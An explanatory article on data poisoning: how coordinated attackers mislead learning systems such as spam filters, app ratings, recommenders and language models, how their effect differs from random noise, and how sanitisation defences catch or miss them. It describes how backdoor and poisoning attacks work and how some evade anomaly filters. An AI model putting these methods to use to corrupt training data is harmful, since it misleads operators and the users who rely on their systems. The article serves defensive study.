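# Detecting coordinated attackers who mislead a learning system, as distinct from noisy users

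## Kinds of misleading input and where they come from

A *learning system* is software whose behaviour changes with the data or feedback that users and outsiders supply. Many such systems keep learning after their release. For example, email providers adjust their spam filters when users report messages. Shops and video sites rank products by customer ratings, and chatbot companies train their chatbots on web text and users' thumbs-up votes.

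The operator of such a system cannot vet these people, and some of what they send in is wrong. Some of the wrong input is *noise*, errors that people make without meaning to mislead and largely independently of one another. Some comes from *honest dissenters*, who report sincerely but disagree with most other users. And some may come from a *coordinated attack*, in which several accounts, run by one person or by many, follow a common plan to make the system learn something false or harmful. Security researchers use *poisoning* to mean corrupting what a system learns through misleading training data or feedback. All three groups use the same controls, but an operator has to tell them apart to stop poisoning without silencing honest users.

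### From a click to a changed filter

When a Gmail user clicks "Report spam" on an advert for watches, the message goes to the spam folder and Google receives a copy that it may analyse, as Google's *Report spam in Gmail* explains. The click creates a stored record containing a message, a label and a source. A *source* is the account, device, website or organisation to which the operator can attribute an input. A spam report has at least two sources, the account that clicked and the sender of the message, and either can mislead the system.

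Google trains its filters on these records. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the signals they use: the sender's network address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the mail. It does not explain how Google weighs these signals, so the retraining step is easier to follow in SpamBayes, a simpler filter that *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail. SpamBayes gives every word in its stored messages a score for how strongly the word indicates spam. It combines the scores of the words in a new message into one number, then uses two thresholds to classify the message as spam, unsure, or "ham" (legitimate mail).

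Leaving aside the smoothing and other corrections that SpamBayes applies, a word's score is the proportion of stored messages containing it that are labelled spam. If 40 stored messages contain "watches" and 30 of them are labelled spam, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. Our user's report raises it only to 31/41, about 0.76. If a hundred accounts then each mark one watch advert as "not spam", the score falls to 31/141, about 0.22, and the next watch advert is much more likely to reach the inbox of everyone who shares the filter.

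Users can also mislead a spam filter by doing nothing. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, point out that when labels come from a "report spam" button, operators assume that unreported mail is legitimate. But a busy user may not correct a wrongly sorted message. *SURF* (2020), a method for learning from users' corrections, therefore estimates how busy each user is instead of treating a lack of corrections as agreement. The patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes asking selected users to vote on a sample of their incoming mail, including both spam and legitimate messages.

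### Five kinds of contributor

| Contributor | Intent | Pattern of errors | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | To report truly | Few and scattered | Agrees with others because all judge the same thing |
| Careless | None to mislead | Scattered slips, or the same answer every time | Slight, greater on confusing items |
| Honestly dissenting | To report truly | Steady disagreement on particular items | Shared tastes or beliefs, no plan |
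| Lone malicious | To mislead | Wrong where it serves a purpose, perhaps right elsewhere | None |
| Coordinated | To mislead, under a common plan | Similar wrong inputs from several accounts | The plan itself |

Even people who are trying to label messages correctly often make mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz cite error rates of 3 to 7% for people whom researchers explicitly asked to sort mail. They also worked with 80,476 messages that volunteers on the web had labelled, and drew two volunteer labels for each message. Each set of labels disagreed with the careful labels of the corpus's organisers on just under 7% of the messages. If these errors had been independent, both labels would have been wrong on about 380 messages. By the counts in the paper, both were wrong on 1,467, nearly four times as many. Evidently some messages mislead many honest people in the same way, or the organisers' labels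 are themselves open to dispute. Honest users' errors are therefore only approximately independent, and a cluster of identical errors is not by itself evidence of coordination.

Careless people can also agree with one another out of laziness. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) simulated two kinds of bad annotators (people who label data). One kind answered at random, and the other always gave the most common answer in the dataset. Every method tested for removing bad annotators beat the baseline on the random kind, but most struggled with the kind that always gave the same answer. The methods tend to remove annotators whose answers are far from the average, so they can miss someone who always gives the most common answer and remove an honest person who disagrees with the majority.

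In spam filtering, dissent arises over "gray mail", which one reasonable user wants and another regards as spam, such as newsletters and daily jokes. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) compared four ways of finding it and got the most reliable results from mailing campaigns whose near-identical messages had drawn different labels. Such mail has no single correct label, and *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail* (2008) concluded that even an optimal filter will do badly on it unless it takes each user's preferences into account. A dissenter's labels are therefore wrong only by the majority's standard. They also tend to recur, because a person who wants a newsletter this week will probably want it next week.

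A coordinated attacker differs from a lone malicious contributor in using multiple accounts. A shopkeeper who reports a rival's mail as spam from his own address acts alone. If he opens fifty accounts to do it, the attack is coordinated, even though only one person is behind it. Attackers also hijack existing accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) examines four months of votes at a large webmail provider and reports that spammers used hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own mail. It identifies 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. A hijacked account belongs to a real person and may have years of honest reports behind it.

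### Behaviour is visible, intent is not

The column for intent in the table is one that no operator can fill in from data. The records show which account clicked, on what and when. A "not spam" click on the watch advert may come from a collector who wants it, from someone whose finger slipped, or from the advertiser. *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback* (2008) describes real feedback as "often mistaken, inconsistent, or even maliciously inaccurate", and all of it reaches the filter as the same label. Every statement about intent is an inference from behaviour, and it can go wrong in two directions. A *false positive* is an honest user or input that the operator wrongly flags as hostile, and a *false negative* is a hostile one that passes as honest. (Filter designers use the same pair of terms for mail: legitimate mail that the filter blocks, and spam that it lets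 through.)

An operator can get firmer evidence by using a *check item*, which the source must answer and whose right answer the operator already knows. A wrong answer shows that the source erred, but not why. A right answer doesn't show that the source is honest, since an attacker with one narrow aim can be accurate about everything else. Gray mail cannot serve as a check item because nobody has the right answer to it.

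### Tay, Gmail and the CNN app

In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it imitated a young American woman. Within hours it was posting racist remarks, and within 24 hours Microsoft deactivated it, according to the BBC's *Tay*. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, then apologised on 25 March, describing a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" and admitting "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

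Lee did not say how the attack worked. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reported that many observers believed users told Tay to "repeat after me" and that the bot both parroted the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. If Tay only repeated words on command, it learned nothing, and users abused a feature rather than poisoning the system. eWeek reported that Tay went from parroting to making charged remarks of its own, which fits the idea that it learned. Still, Tay is a weaker example of poisoning than its fame suggests, and the evidence that the attack was coordinated is mainly Microsoft's own statement.

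The mechanism is clearer in the Gmail case. Bursztein (2018), a Google engineer, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to throw the filter off by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this "model skewing". The attackers want to move the filter's learned boundary between good mail and bad so that their next campaign is classified as good. This is the watch example on a much larger scale. The account is an insider's, and Bursztein does not say whether any of the four attempts succeeded, but the motive is plain, since spammers make money when their mail gets through.

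Bursztein treats attacks on innocent content separately, as "feedback weaponization", and his main example is the campaign against the American news channel CNN's mobile app. On 5 July 2017, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan started a thread called "Operation: Mobile Assault", which told readers to give the app one star. CNN had just tracked down the maker of a video that showed Donald Trump wrestling a figure representing the channel, and some people read its statement about the man as a threat. Other people copied the instructions to more message boards, and within nine hours the app had more than 2,000 one-star reviews, as Digiday's *CNN’s mobile app is under siege from Trump supporters* recounts. An update on 10 July reset the app's rating in Apple's store. People then called for more one-star reviews, and over 95% of the new version's reviews gave one star.

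An average of ratings is a very simple learning system, and its design affected how fast the campaign worked. Apple's average for the app's current version collapsed at once. Wyrich, in *CNN apps on Android, Apple hit with flood of one-star reviews*, reports that the app still averaged 3.8 on Google's store that Friday, although most recent reviews gave it one star. Some days later, Digiday reported a one-star rating on both stores. A likely reason for the lag is that new ratings on Google's store had to outweigh a longer history of ratings. In a hypothetical example, adding 2,000 one-star ratings to 500 four-star ratings lowers the average to 1.6, but adding them to 50,000 four-star ratings lowers it only to 3.9.

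The public thread shows that somebody planned the campaign, but not what each reviewer intended. One reviewer, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *CNN app savaged as ‘fake news’ by reviewers*, complained of "a sharp decline in journalistic integrity in the past year or so" and may well have meant it. Appfigures, a firm that analyses app stores, called the episode a focused political attack in *CNN for iOS Gets Hit with “Fake” Reviews*, but found it hard to tell bots from unhappy users. Whether organised protest of this kind is an attack at all is disputed, and the tactic is not limited to one party. In 2020, Trump's campaign app collected more than 103,000 one-star reviews, according to Fortune's *TikTok teens target the Trump campaign again* (2020).

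A surge can also arise without any thread. *United's Mobile App Is Being Hammered with Negative Reviews* (Lin, 2017) showed that negative reviews of United Airlines' iPhone app reached a single-day record on 11 April 2017, the day after the airline's treatment of a passenger on an overbooked flight caused outrage. Lin attributes the surge to appalled customers and mentions no organiser. Ratings from customers who share a grievance can look much like ratings from people who planned them together.

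### General damage and narrow targets

Attackers also differ in how much of the system they want to disrupt. Barreno and colleagues call an attack indiscriminate if it aims to cause errors across a broad class of inputs and targeted if it aims at one particular input, with a range of cases in between. They also separate attacks that get harmful input accepted (like the Gmail spammers') from attacks that get good input rejected. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) still uses this second division, sorting attackers' goals into integrity and availability, with privacy as a third.

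Barreno and colleagues tried both scopes on the spam filter SpamBayes. In their "dictionary attack", the attacker sends spam stuffed with ordinary vocabulary. The recipient's system correctly labels the messages as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words indicate spam. With about ten such messages in a training inbox of 1,000, the share of legitimate mail that the filter recognised fell from about 97% to 66% when the attacker used a spellchecker's dictionary, and to 47% with a list of 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, which included slang and misspellings. The sender misled the filter without anyone submitting a false label, and a contributor who labelled the messages accurately would have helped the attack succeed.

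Their "focused attack" targets a single future email, such as an order a competitor is waiting for. The attacker guesses words the email will contain and sends spam full of them. With the same share of attack messages, the filter still classified the target email as legitimate in 78% of cases when a tenth of the words were guessed correctly, 5.8% when half were, and 0% when all were. Users soon notice a dictionary attack because good mail goes missing every day, but the victim of a focused attack loses one message that they may not have known was coming. A test on a general sample of mail can easily miss the damage, because the sample may contain nothing like that message.

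## Why coordinated errors do more damage than random ones

A focused attack works because all of its messages push the filter in the same direction, whereas careless users' mistakes push it in different directions and largely cancel out.

Suppose 1,000 honest raters vote on whether a watch advert is spam. The advert is spam, and each rater independently gets it right 60% of the time. On average, 600 vote "spam" and 400 vote "not spam", so the right answer leads by 200. If 200 more people join and vote at random, about 100 of them vote each way, so the count becomes about 700 to 500 and the lead stays at about 200. But if the advertiser controls the 200 new accounts and they all vote "not spam", the vote is tied at about 600 to 600.

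An advertiser who hijacks existing accounts needs fewer of them than one who creates new accounts. Each hijacked account adds a wrong vote and removes an honest rater, who would have added 0.2 votes to the right answer's lead on average. The lead therefore shrinks by 1.2 votes per account, so about 167 hijacked accounts turn a 200-vote lead into a tie.

### What independence contributes

These counts are averages, and the real count varies from one poll to the next. If each right vote scores +1 and each wrong vote scores −1, the lead is the sum of the scores. The standard deviation measures how far the lead typically strays from its average. Its square, the variance, is easier to work with because the variances of independent votes add up. An honest rater's score averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and has a variance of 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A thousand honest raters therefore have a total variance of 960,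 which gives the lead a standard deviation of √960, or about 31. Adding 200 random voters, each with a variance of 1, raises the total variance to 1,160 and the standard deviation to about 34.

| Voters added to the 1,000 | Average lead | Standard deviation | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 31 | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 200 who vote at random | 200 | 34 | About 2 in a billion |
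| 200 who all copy one coin toss | 200 | 202 | About 25% |
| 200 who all vote wrong | 0 | 31 | About 50% |

Voters who all copy one coin toss are each right half the time, like the random voters, but their votes are not independent. In half of all polls they all vote wrong and cancel the correct answer's lead, and the wrong answer then wins about half of those polls.

In general, *m* random voters shift the lead by about √*m*, while *m* coordinated voters shift it by *m*. It would take about 9,000 random voters to give the wrong answer even a 2% chance of winning. Real careless users do somewhat more harm than random voters because their errors, like those of Cormack and Kołcz's volunteers, are not fully independent. If every pair among the 200 random voters had a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation of their combined vote would rise from 14 to 47.

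The advertiser needs as many as 200 accounts only because honest raters clearly favour the right answer. If they were evenly split, their lead would average zero with a standard deviation of about 32, and 64 coordinated accounts would win about 98% of the time. With a million evenly split raters, 2,000 accounts (0.2% of the total) would have the same chance. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves a general version of this for nearly all common voting rules. If *n* people vote independently and every candidate has a real chance of winning, a coalition much smaller than √*n* almost never changes the result, while one much larger than √*n* can almost always elect whomever it likes. More generally, *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) distinguishes large elections in which the number of voters needed grows with √*n* from those in which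 it grows with *n*, as it does when the honest majority is clear.

### Random and malicious errors in learning theory

Random and coordinated errors differ in much the same way when a filter learns a rule from many examples, which is harder than settling one vote. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies random errors. The learner has a list of *N* candidate rules, one of which is correct. It receives randomly drawn examples, and each label is wrong with probability η (eta), independently of the rest. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. It succeeds if that rule misjudges less than a share ε (epsilon) of future examples, and it may fail with probability at most δ (delta).

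If random noise flips each label with probability η, a candidate rule that misjudges a share *d* of examples disagrees with a label in two cases. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, with probability *d*(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, with probability (1 − *d*)η. The total is η + *d*(1 − 2η). The correct rule has *d* = 0, so it disagrees with a share η of the labels, whereas a rule with an error of at least ε disagrees with at least η + ε(1 − 2η). For ε = 0.05, these shares are 20% and 23% when η = 0.2, and 40% and 41% when η = 0.4. As long as η is below one half, the correct rule disagrees with fewer labels on average, and the learner can find it with enough examples. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information.

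The price of noise is more data. Angluin and Laird's argument implies that (2/*g*²) × ln(2*N*/δ) examples are enough, where *g* is the gap ε(1 − 2η) and ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that means about 27,000 examples at 20% noise and 244,000 at 40%. Without noise, 230 would do. (Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing, although Angluin and Laird give a fast method for one important class of rules.)

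More data does not solve the problem of malicious errors. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) analyses a model that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1985. With probability β, an example comes from an adversary who knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and who can submit any message with any label. Otherwise the example is honest. The learner must keep its error below ε on spam and on legitimate mail separately. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but the most trivial classes of rules, no learner can guarantee this unless β is below ε/(1 + ε), however much data and computing power it has. At ε = 0.05 the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A filter that must get 95% of mail right can therefore cope with 40% random label errors but not with 5% malicious examples.

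The proof constructs two situations that look identical to the learner. For example, 95% of spam might be watch adverts and 95% of legitimate mail might be work messages. The rest is wine offers and charity appeals. One is spam and the other is legitimate, and the filter has to learn which.

Suppose wine offers are spam and charity appeals are legitimate. When the adversary supplies a spam example, he supplies a charity appeal, and when he supplies a legitimate example, he supplies a wine offer. If β, the fraction of examples he supplies, is 1/21 (0.05/1.05), then 21 spam examples contain on average 19 watch adverts, one genuine wine offer and one false charity appeal. If charity appeals are the spam instead and the adversary does the reverse, 21 spam examples still contain on average 19 watch adverts, one wine offer and one charity appeal. The legitimate examples also match in the two cases,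 so the filter can only guess which case it is in. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 5% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail.

Like the advertiser in the vote, the adversary has forced a tie between right and wrong labels, but only for wine offers and charity appeals, where honest examples are few. Random errors at the same rate would be spread across all kinds of mail, and 20 out of 21 wine offers would still have the right label.

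Kearns and Li's limit applies to filters that always give the same answer to the same message. A filter that decided each wine offer and charity appeal by coin toss would misjudge only half of them in either situation. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a strategy with randomised rules that tolerates a malicious share of nearly 2ε/(1 + 2ε), or about 9.1% at ε = 0.05. But staying under the limit doesn't guarantee success. Kearns and Li show that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements works if β is below ε/4, which is only 1.25% here.

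An adversary can also cause more error if it can choose which honest examples to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates Kearns and Li's limit as the best error that a non-random rule can achieve, β/(1 − β). If the adversary sees all the honest examples before choosing which to corrupt, the best error is 2β. For β = 1%, these errors are about 1% and 2%. Even such low average errors can be harmful because the adversary decides where the errors fall, and 1% of all mail may be every message from one sender.

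These are worst-case results, and few real attackers know as much as the adversary Kearns and Li assume. The attacker's share of the training data is also not always the right quantity to measure, because some attacks on language models need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set.

### Forty users against a video recommender

Everyone in the vote takes part, but most people who use a website never give explicit feedback, so a small group that does can supply much of the signal. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a group could do to a recommender that filters videos using "Not Interested" clicks. Some of the same researchers introduced this kind of recommender in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025).

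The recommender gives each video a risk score, which estimates how likely a user is to click "Not Interested". It removes videos that score above a cut-off, ranks the rest and fills gaps with videos the user has already watched and not flagged. The same cut-off applies to everyone. The operator sets it using records from a separate group of users, the calibration set, and chooses the mildest cut-off that keeps the average share of unwanted videos in their lists below a chosen limit, α. A statistical method called conformal risk control then guarantees that limit, on average, for new users who resemble those in the calibration set.

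Honest users flag well under 1% of the videos they see, so a few attackers who flag many more can account for much of the average flag rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3,960 honest users each flag 0.1% of their videos and 40 attackers each flag 10%. The attackers, 1% of users, contribute half of the average. If the operator wants to cut the average by a quarter and the attackers' flagged videos stay in their lists, the filter has to remove about half of the videos honest users dislike, along with many harmless ones. Attackers have the most effect when they flag videos with low risk scores, because the filter removes those last.

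De Toni and colleagues prove that each attacker uses up part of the limit α on unwanted videos. If there are *K* attackers among *Q* calibration users, and flagged videos make up an average share *r* of the attackers' lists, the unwanted share for honest users falls to at most α − *rK*/(*Q* + 1), or to zero if that is negative. Honest users therefore get a stronger guarantee against unwanted videos but worse recommendations.

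De Toni and colleagues measured the loss in simulations on KuaiRand, a public dataset of real interactions from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They turned randomly chosen calibration users into attackers by changing their reports, then recomputed the cut-off and examined the lists of 20 videos that other users would receive. Their main measure of ranking quality, nDCG, gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for a perfect order. With a target of 25% less unwanted content, 40 attackers (1% of the calibration users) reduced nDCG by up to 20%, although each flagged at most 1% of the videos they saw. The paper's formula subtracts one score from the other, so this seems to mean a drop of 0.2 points rather than a fifth of the original score. When the attackers flagged 10% of their videos, up to 80% of the videos recommended to honest users were repeats.

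The largest losses require attackers to know the hidden risk scores. De Toni and colleagues also tried strategies that use only what the app displays, such as flagging the videos with the most likes. When about eight attackers flagged 10% of their videos, nDCG fell by about 10% if they knew the risk scores and by about 2% if they used likes. At reporting rates below 1%, the strategies based on displayed information did little harm. Attackers who can't see the scores would therefore have to report much more to have a similar effect, which would make them easier to notice.

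The attackers also failed to suppress content of their choice. In one test they flagged every video with a particular tag, about 10% of what they saw. Videos with that tag lost no more exposure than when the attackers flagged the same number of videos at random. The calibration step depends on how many videos people flag, not which ones, so the attack could only make the filter stricter for all videos.

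This result may not hold for other recommenders, because the simulations never retrained the ranking model or the risk scores. If a platform learned its risk scores from new reports, attackers would have another way to influence its recommendations. De Toni and colleagues cite Baumann and Mendler-Dünner's work on music recommendation, in which fans who controlled as little as 0.01% of the training data could promote a chosen artist by reordering their playlists.

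The proposed repair calculates a separate cut-off for each user from that user's own history, so that an attacker's reports change only the attacker's recommendations. Against the best-informed attackers, it raised nDCG by up to 0.3 compared with the shared cut-off and removed about 99% of the repeats. Some of this gain is probably unrelated to the attack, because most users flag very little and a personal cut-off therefore has to replace only about 1.5 videos per list.

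Personal cut-offs need a lot of data about each user. The calibration formula adds a safety margin of 1/(*Q* + 1) to the measured risk, where *Q* is now the number of records for one person. With 20 records, the margin alone is 1/21, so the system cannot guarantee that person less than about 4.8% unwanted content. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving new users a default setting, perhaps borrowed from similar users, and refining it as they give feedback.

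Giving each user a personal cut-off also helps with honest people who report a lot. Someone who keeps clicking "Not Interested" because the feed is repetitive pushes a shared cut-off in the same direction as an attacker does. The stricter filter then produces more repeats, which may lead to more clicks. A personal cut-off keeps that loop within one feed, and the operator does not need to know why the person is clicking.

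### When the difference matters little

Some systems can tolerate frequent errors. Kearns and Li's limit rises with the error that the operator is willing to accept, and at ε = 0.3 it reaches 23%. A small group is less of a threat to a music service that expects listeners to skip every third song than to a filter that must not lose a customer's order. A clear honest majority also limits the damage. If 95% of the 1,000 raters recognised the watch advert as spam, the advertiser would need 900 accounts to force a tie.

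Independence also helps little when there are few inputs to average. By the √*m* rule, 100 coordinated accounts shift a vote about ten times as far as 100 random voters, but four coordinated accounts shift it only twice as far as four random voters. For a product with three ratings, one careless rating can distort the average as much as a hostile one, and the operator needs more ratings in either case.

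Finally, there may be nobody who would gain from misleading the system. Volunteers who transcribe old weather records make plenty of mistakes, but probably nobody would open dozens of accounts to falsify rainfall figures from 1887. The project can therefore treat wrong entries as noise and ask several people to read each page. However, a motive can appear overnight, as happened with CNN's app in July 2017.

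## Checking each input for anomalies

When somebody has a motive to mislead the system, the operator can start by checking the inputs, ignoring who sent them. The usual procedure, which security researchers call data sanitisation, is to score every training example for how odd or harmful it seems, discard the highest scorers and train on the rest. The reasoning is that an example that closely resembles honest ones will hardly change what the system learns, so an attacker has to send something different.

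### Distance from the bulk of the data

The simplest score is an example's distance from the average of all examples with the same label. Suppose a filter records each message's length and number of links. Messages labelled spam average 200 words and four links, with standard deviations of 150 words and two links. A message labelled spam with 500 words and ten links is two standard deviations above the average in length and three in links, so its distance is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. A message containing 90,000 dictionary words is about 600 standard deviations above the average length.

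Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe this filter and four variants:

- The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the average spam message to the average legitimate one.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures how far an example is from the fifth-closest other example.
- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that the model fits worst.
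- The subspace filter finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data and discards examples that lie far outside them.

The operator typically sets the threshold to discard a fixed share, such as 5% of each class. The averages have to be computed with the poisoned examples included, since nobody knows yet which ones they are. This matters little when attackers supply 3% of the data, but at 30% they can move the averages. Even so, the plain distance filter proved essential in Koh and colleagues' tests, because without some limit on distance, an attacker can change the model as much as they like.

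### Spectral signatures

Distance works less well when the suspicious detail is tiny. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker teaches a model to misjudge any input that carries a chosen mark, called a trigger, and to handle all other inputs normally. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added photographs of planes, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird", to an image collection. One altered pixel is a small change compared with the ordinary differences between photographs, and the method they propose failed on the raw images.

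It worked on the network's *internal representation*, the list of numbers into which a neural network converts an image before choosing a label. Training strengthens whatever helps to predict the label, and here the altered pixel is an excellent clue to "bird". The marked planes therefore end up some way from the real birds. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, poison included.
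2. Take the representations of all examples with one label and subtract their average from each.
3. Find the direction in which the results vary most (in matrix terms, the top singular vector).
4. Score each example by the square of its position along that direction.
5. Discard the highest scorers, in a number equal to 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the operator thinks there could be.
6. Repeat for every other label, then train a new network on what remains.

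The third step finds the poison because a separate group of examples increases the variance of the data in that group's direction. If a share *p* of the examples with one label lies at a distance *D* from the others, the increase is *p*(1 − *p*)*D*². Tran and colleagues prove that the method can reliably tell the groups apart if *D* is at least √(6/*p*) times σ (sigma), where σ is an upper limit on the standard deviation within either group in any direction. For *p* = 5%, the guarantee requires a distance of about 11σ, which adds about 5.7σ² to a variance that would otherwise be at most σ². For *p* = 1%, it requires more than 24σ. The guarantee is thus weakest for small attacks, but these can still succeed. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports backdoors in models of program code that always worked with 1% of the training data poisoned.

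Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, to which they added 250 or 500 poisoned images. In their main results, the network gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images. After they removed suspect images and retrained the network once, that share was within one percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, too few to keep the backdoor working. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into a more varied "pets" class.

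The published procedure also discards clean data. Assuming at most 500 poisoned images, it removes 750 images from each of the ten classes, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so it discards at least 7,000 of the 50,000 clean images, or 14%.

### Reject on negative impact

An operator can also test how an example affects the system instead of checking how the example looks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this in 2008, in the study that introduced the dictionary and focused attacks on the SpamBayes filter. Both attacks are "causative" in Barreno and colleagues' terms because they alter the filter's training. In an "exploratory" attack, the attacker looks for messages that an unchanged filter already misjudges.

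Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on. In later tests by Barreno and colleagues, 1% was also enough to make the filter useless.

Their main defence, *reject on negative impact* (RONI), compares small filters trained with and without the message in question. The operator draws 20 messages for training and 50 for testing, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and counts how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong. The operator does this five times with different draws and rejects the message if the average increase in errors is large. The training set is kept small because one extra message among 10,000 would barely change the results.

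Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Training on any dictionary attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between these two numbers catches every attack message with no false positives. Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as small and preliminary.

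RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam, because the 50 test messages may include nothing similar to the email the attack targets. The study's other defence adjusted SpamBayes's two thresholds to fit the data instead of rejecting messages. Under a dictionary attack, it kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but almost all real spam was labelled "unsure".

The method has two further drawbacks. It needs five extra training runs per message, which take little compute for a filter that counts words but a lot for a large neural network. The test messages must also be trustworthy, or the attacker can influence the test too. Koh and colleagues point out that an operator with plenty of trusted data could train on that and ignore the rest. They considered it an open question whether a defense can rely on a small trusted set without rejecting honest examples that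 don't resemble it.

### How a planner gets past the checks

Dictionary messages are easy to catch partly because their senders did not try to disguise them. When messages based on online discussion groups made up 2% of the training set, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the honest mail combined. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could adjust their messages to evade checks on length or vocabulary, but chose not to pursue that arms race.

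Koh and colleagues tested five filters against an attacker who added 3% as much data as the honest users supplied. Each filter discarded 5% of every class, which was more examples in total than the attacker had added. Yet the error rate rose from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier trained on a public collection of Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier of film reviews.

Some filters assess an example by comparing it with a few nearby examples, which a coordinated attacker can supply. The nearest-neighbour filter discards a single strange message because it has no close neighbours, but if six nearly identical strange messages arrive, each has five close neighbours and all six pass. The loss filter has a related weakness. If a group of examples repeats one error, the model can learn that error, and the examples then no longer have a high loss.

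Filters based on class averages are harder to fool in this way because a few examples barely move an average. To get past these filters, the attacker keeps every example just inside the permitted range and relies on all of them pushing the model in the same direction. Koh and colleagues conclude that anomaly detectors are suited to anomalies that arise independently, as noise does. They may remove a careless user's strange mistakes but leave a coordinated group's examples in place.

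The attacks had limits. Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method. When the attacker guessed the training method wrongly, the loss filter removed much of the damage. Their first attack had almost no effect on the task of telling handwritten ones from sevens, which agrees with an earlier proof that the distance and slab filters together protect that dataset against small attacks. Attackers who controlled only the labels also achieved much less than those who controlled the content. An account that can only click "not spam" on other people's mail controls only labels, while a spammer who writes the mail and runs the voting accounts controls both.

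Spectral signatures fail for a similar reason when the poisoned data does not form a separate group. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested them on sets of 800 images, including 100 poisoned images that closely resembled the class they were meant to corrupt. The filter was given the class to examine and should have flagged 135 images per set. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and at best it found almost half of them.

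Poisoned text can look more normal than honest text. A common check discards passages with high *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a passage. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this check on three tasks, with a limit of 5% false positives. The check caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one task and none in the other two. In one of those two, a set of social media posts, the median perplexity was 59 for the poisoned posts and 233 for the clean ones. An operator who knew this could discard the text with the lowest perplexity instead, but would need some way to find out that the poisoned text was more predictable.

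Checks on individual inputs also missed poisoned text in two other tests. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset and ran three text anomaly detectors, each set to flag 2% of the examples. Most configurations found none of the poison. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined text from Poison Fountain, a project that aims to get corrupted material into AI training data. A classifier that selects good web pages for training would have kept 42.6% of this text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages. The classifier selects for good writing, so it can keep false statements that are well written.

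Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that poisoned data survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They claim that a defender could not filter the data out even knowing exactly how it was made.

### Filters that look for what the poison shares

A small group of malicious examples must push the model hard in one direction to have any effect, so an attacker cannot hide every trace of them. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this shared push in collections of captioned images, such as the same phrase recurring in the captions of pictures that have little else in common. Its filter computes six measures based on repeated phrases, whether similar images have similar captions, and what happens when it deletes part of a caption. It gives most weight to examples that rank high on several measures,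 and estimates from the data how many to remove.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with three other filters on 19 attacks. On average, TraceGuard removed 98.4% of the poisoned data and 5.4% of the clean data, while the next best filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned data and 23.0% of the clean data. If those averages held in a collection of a million captioned images, 10,000 of them poisoned, TraceGuard would remove about 9,800 poisoned examples and 53,500 clean ones.

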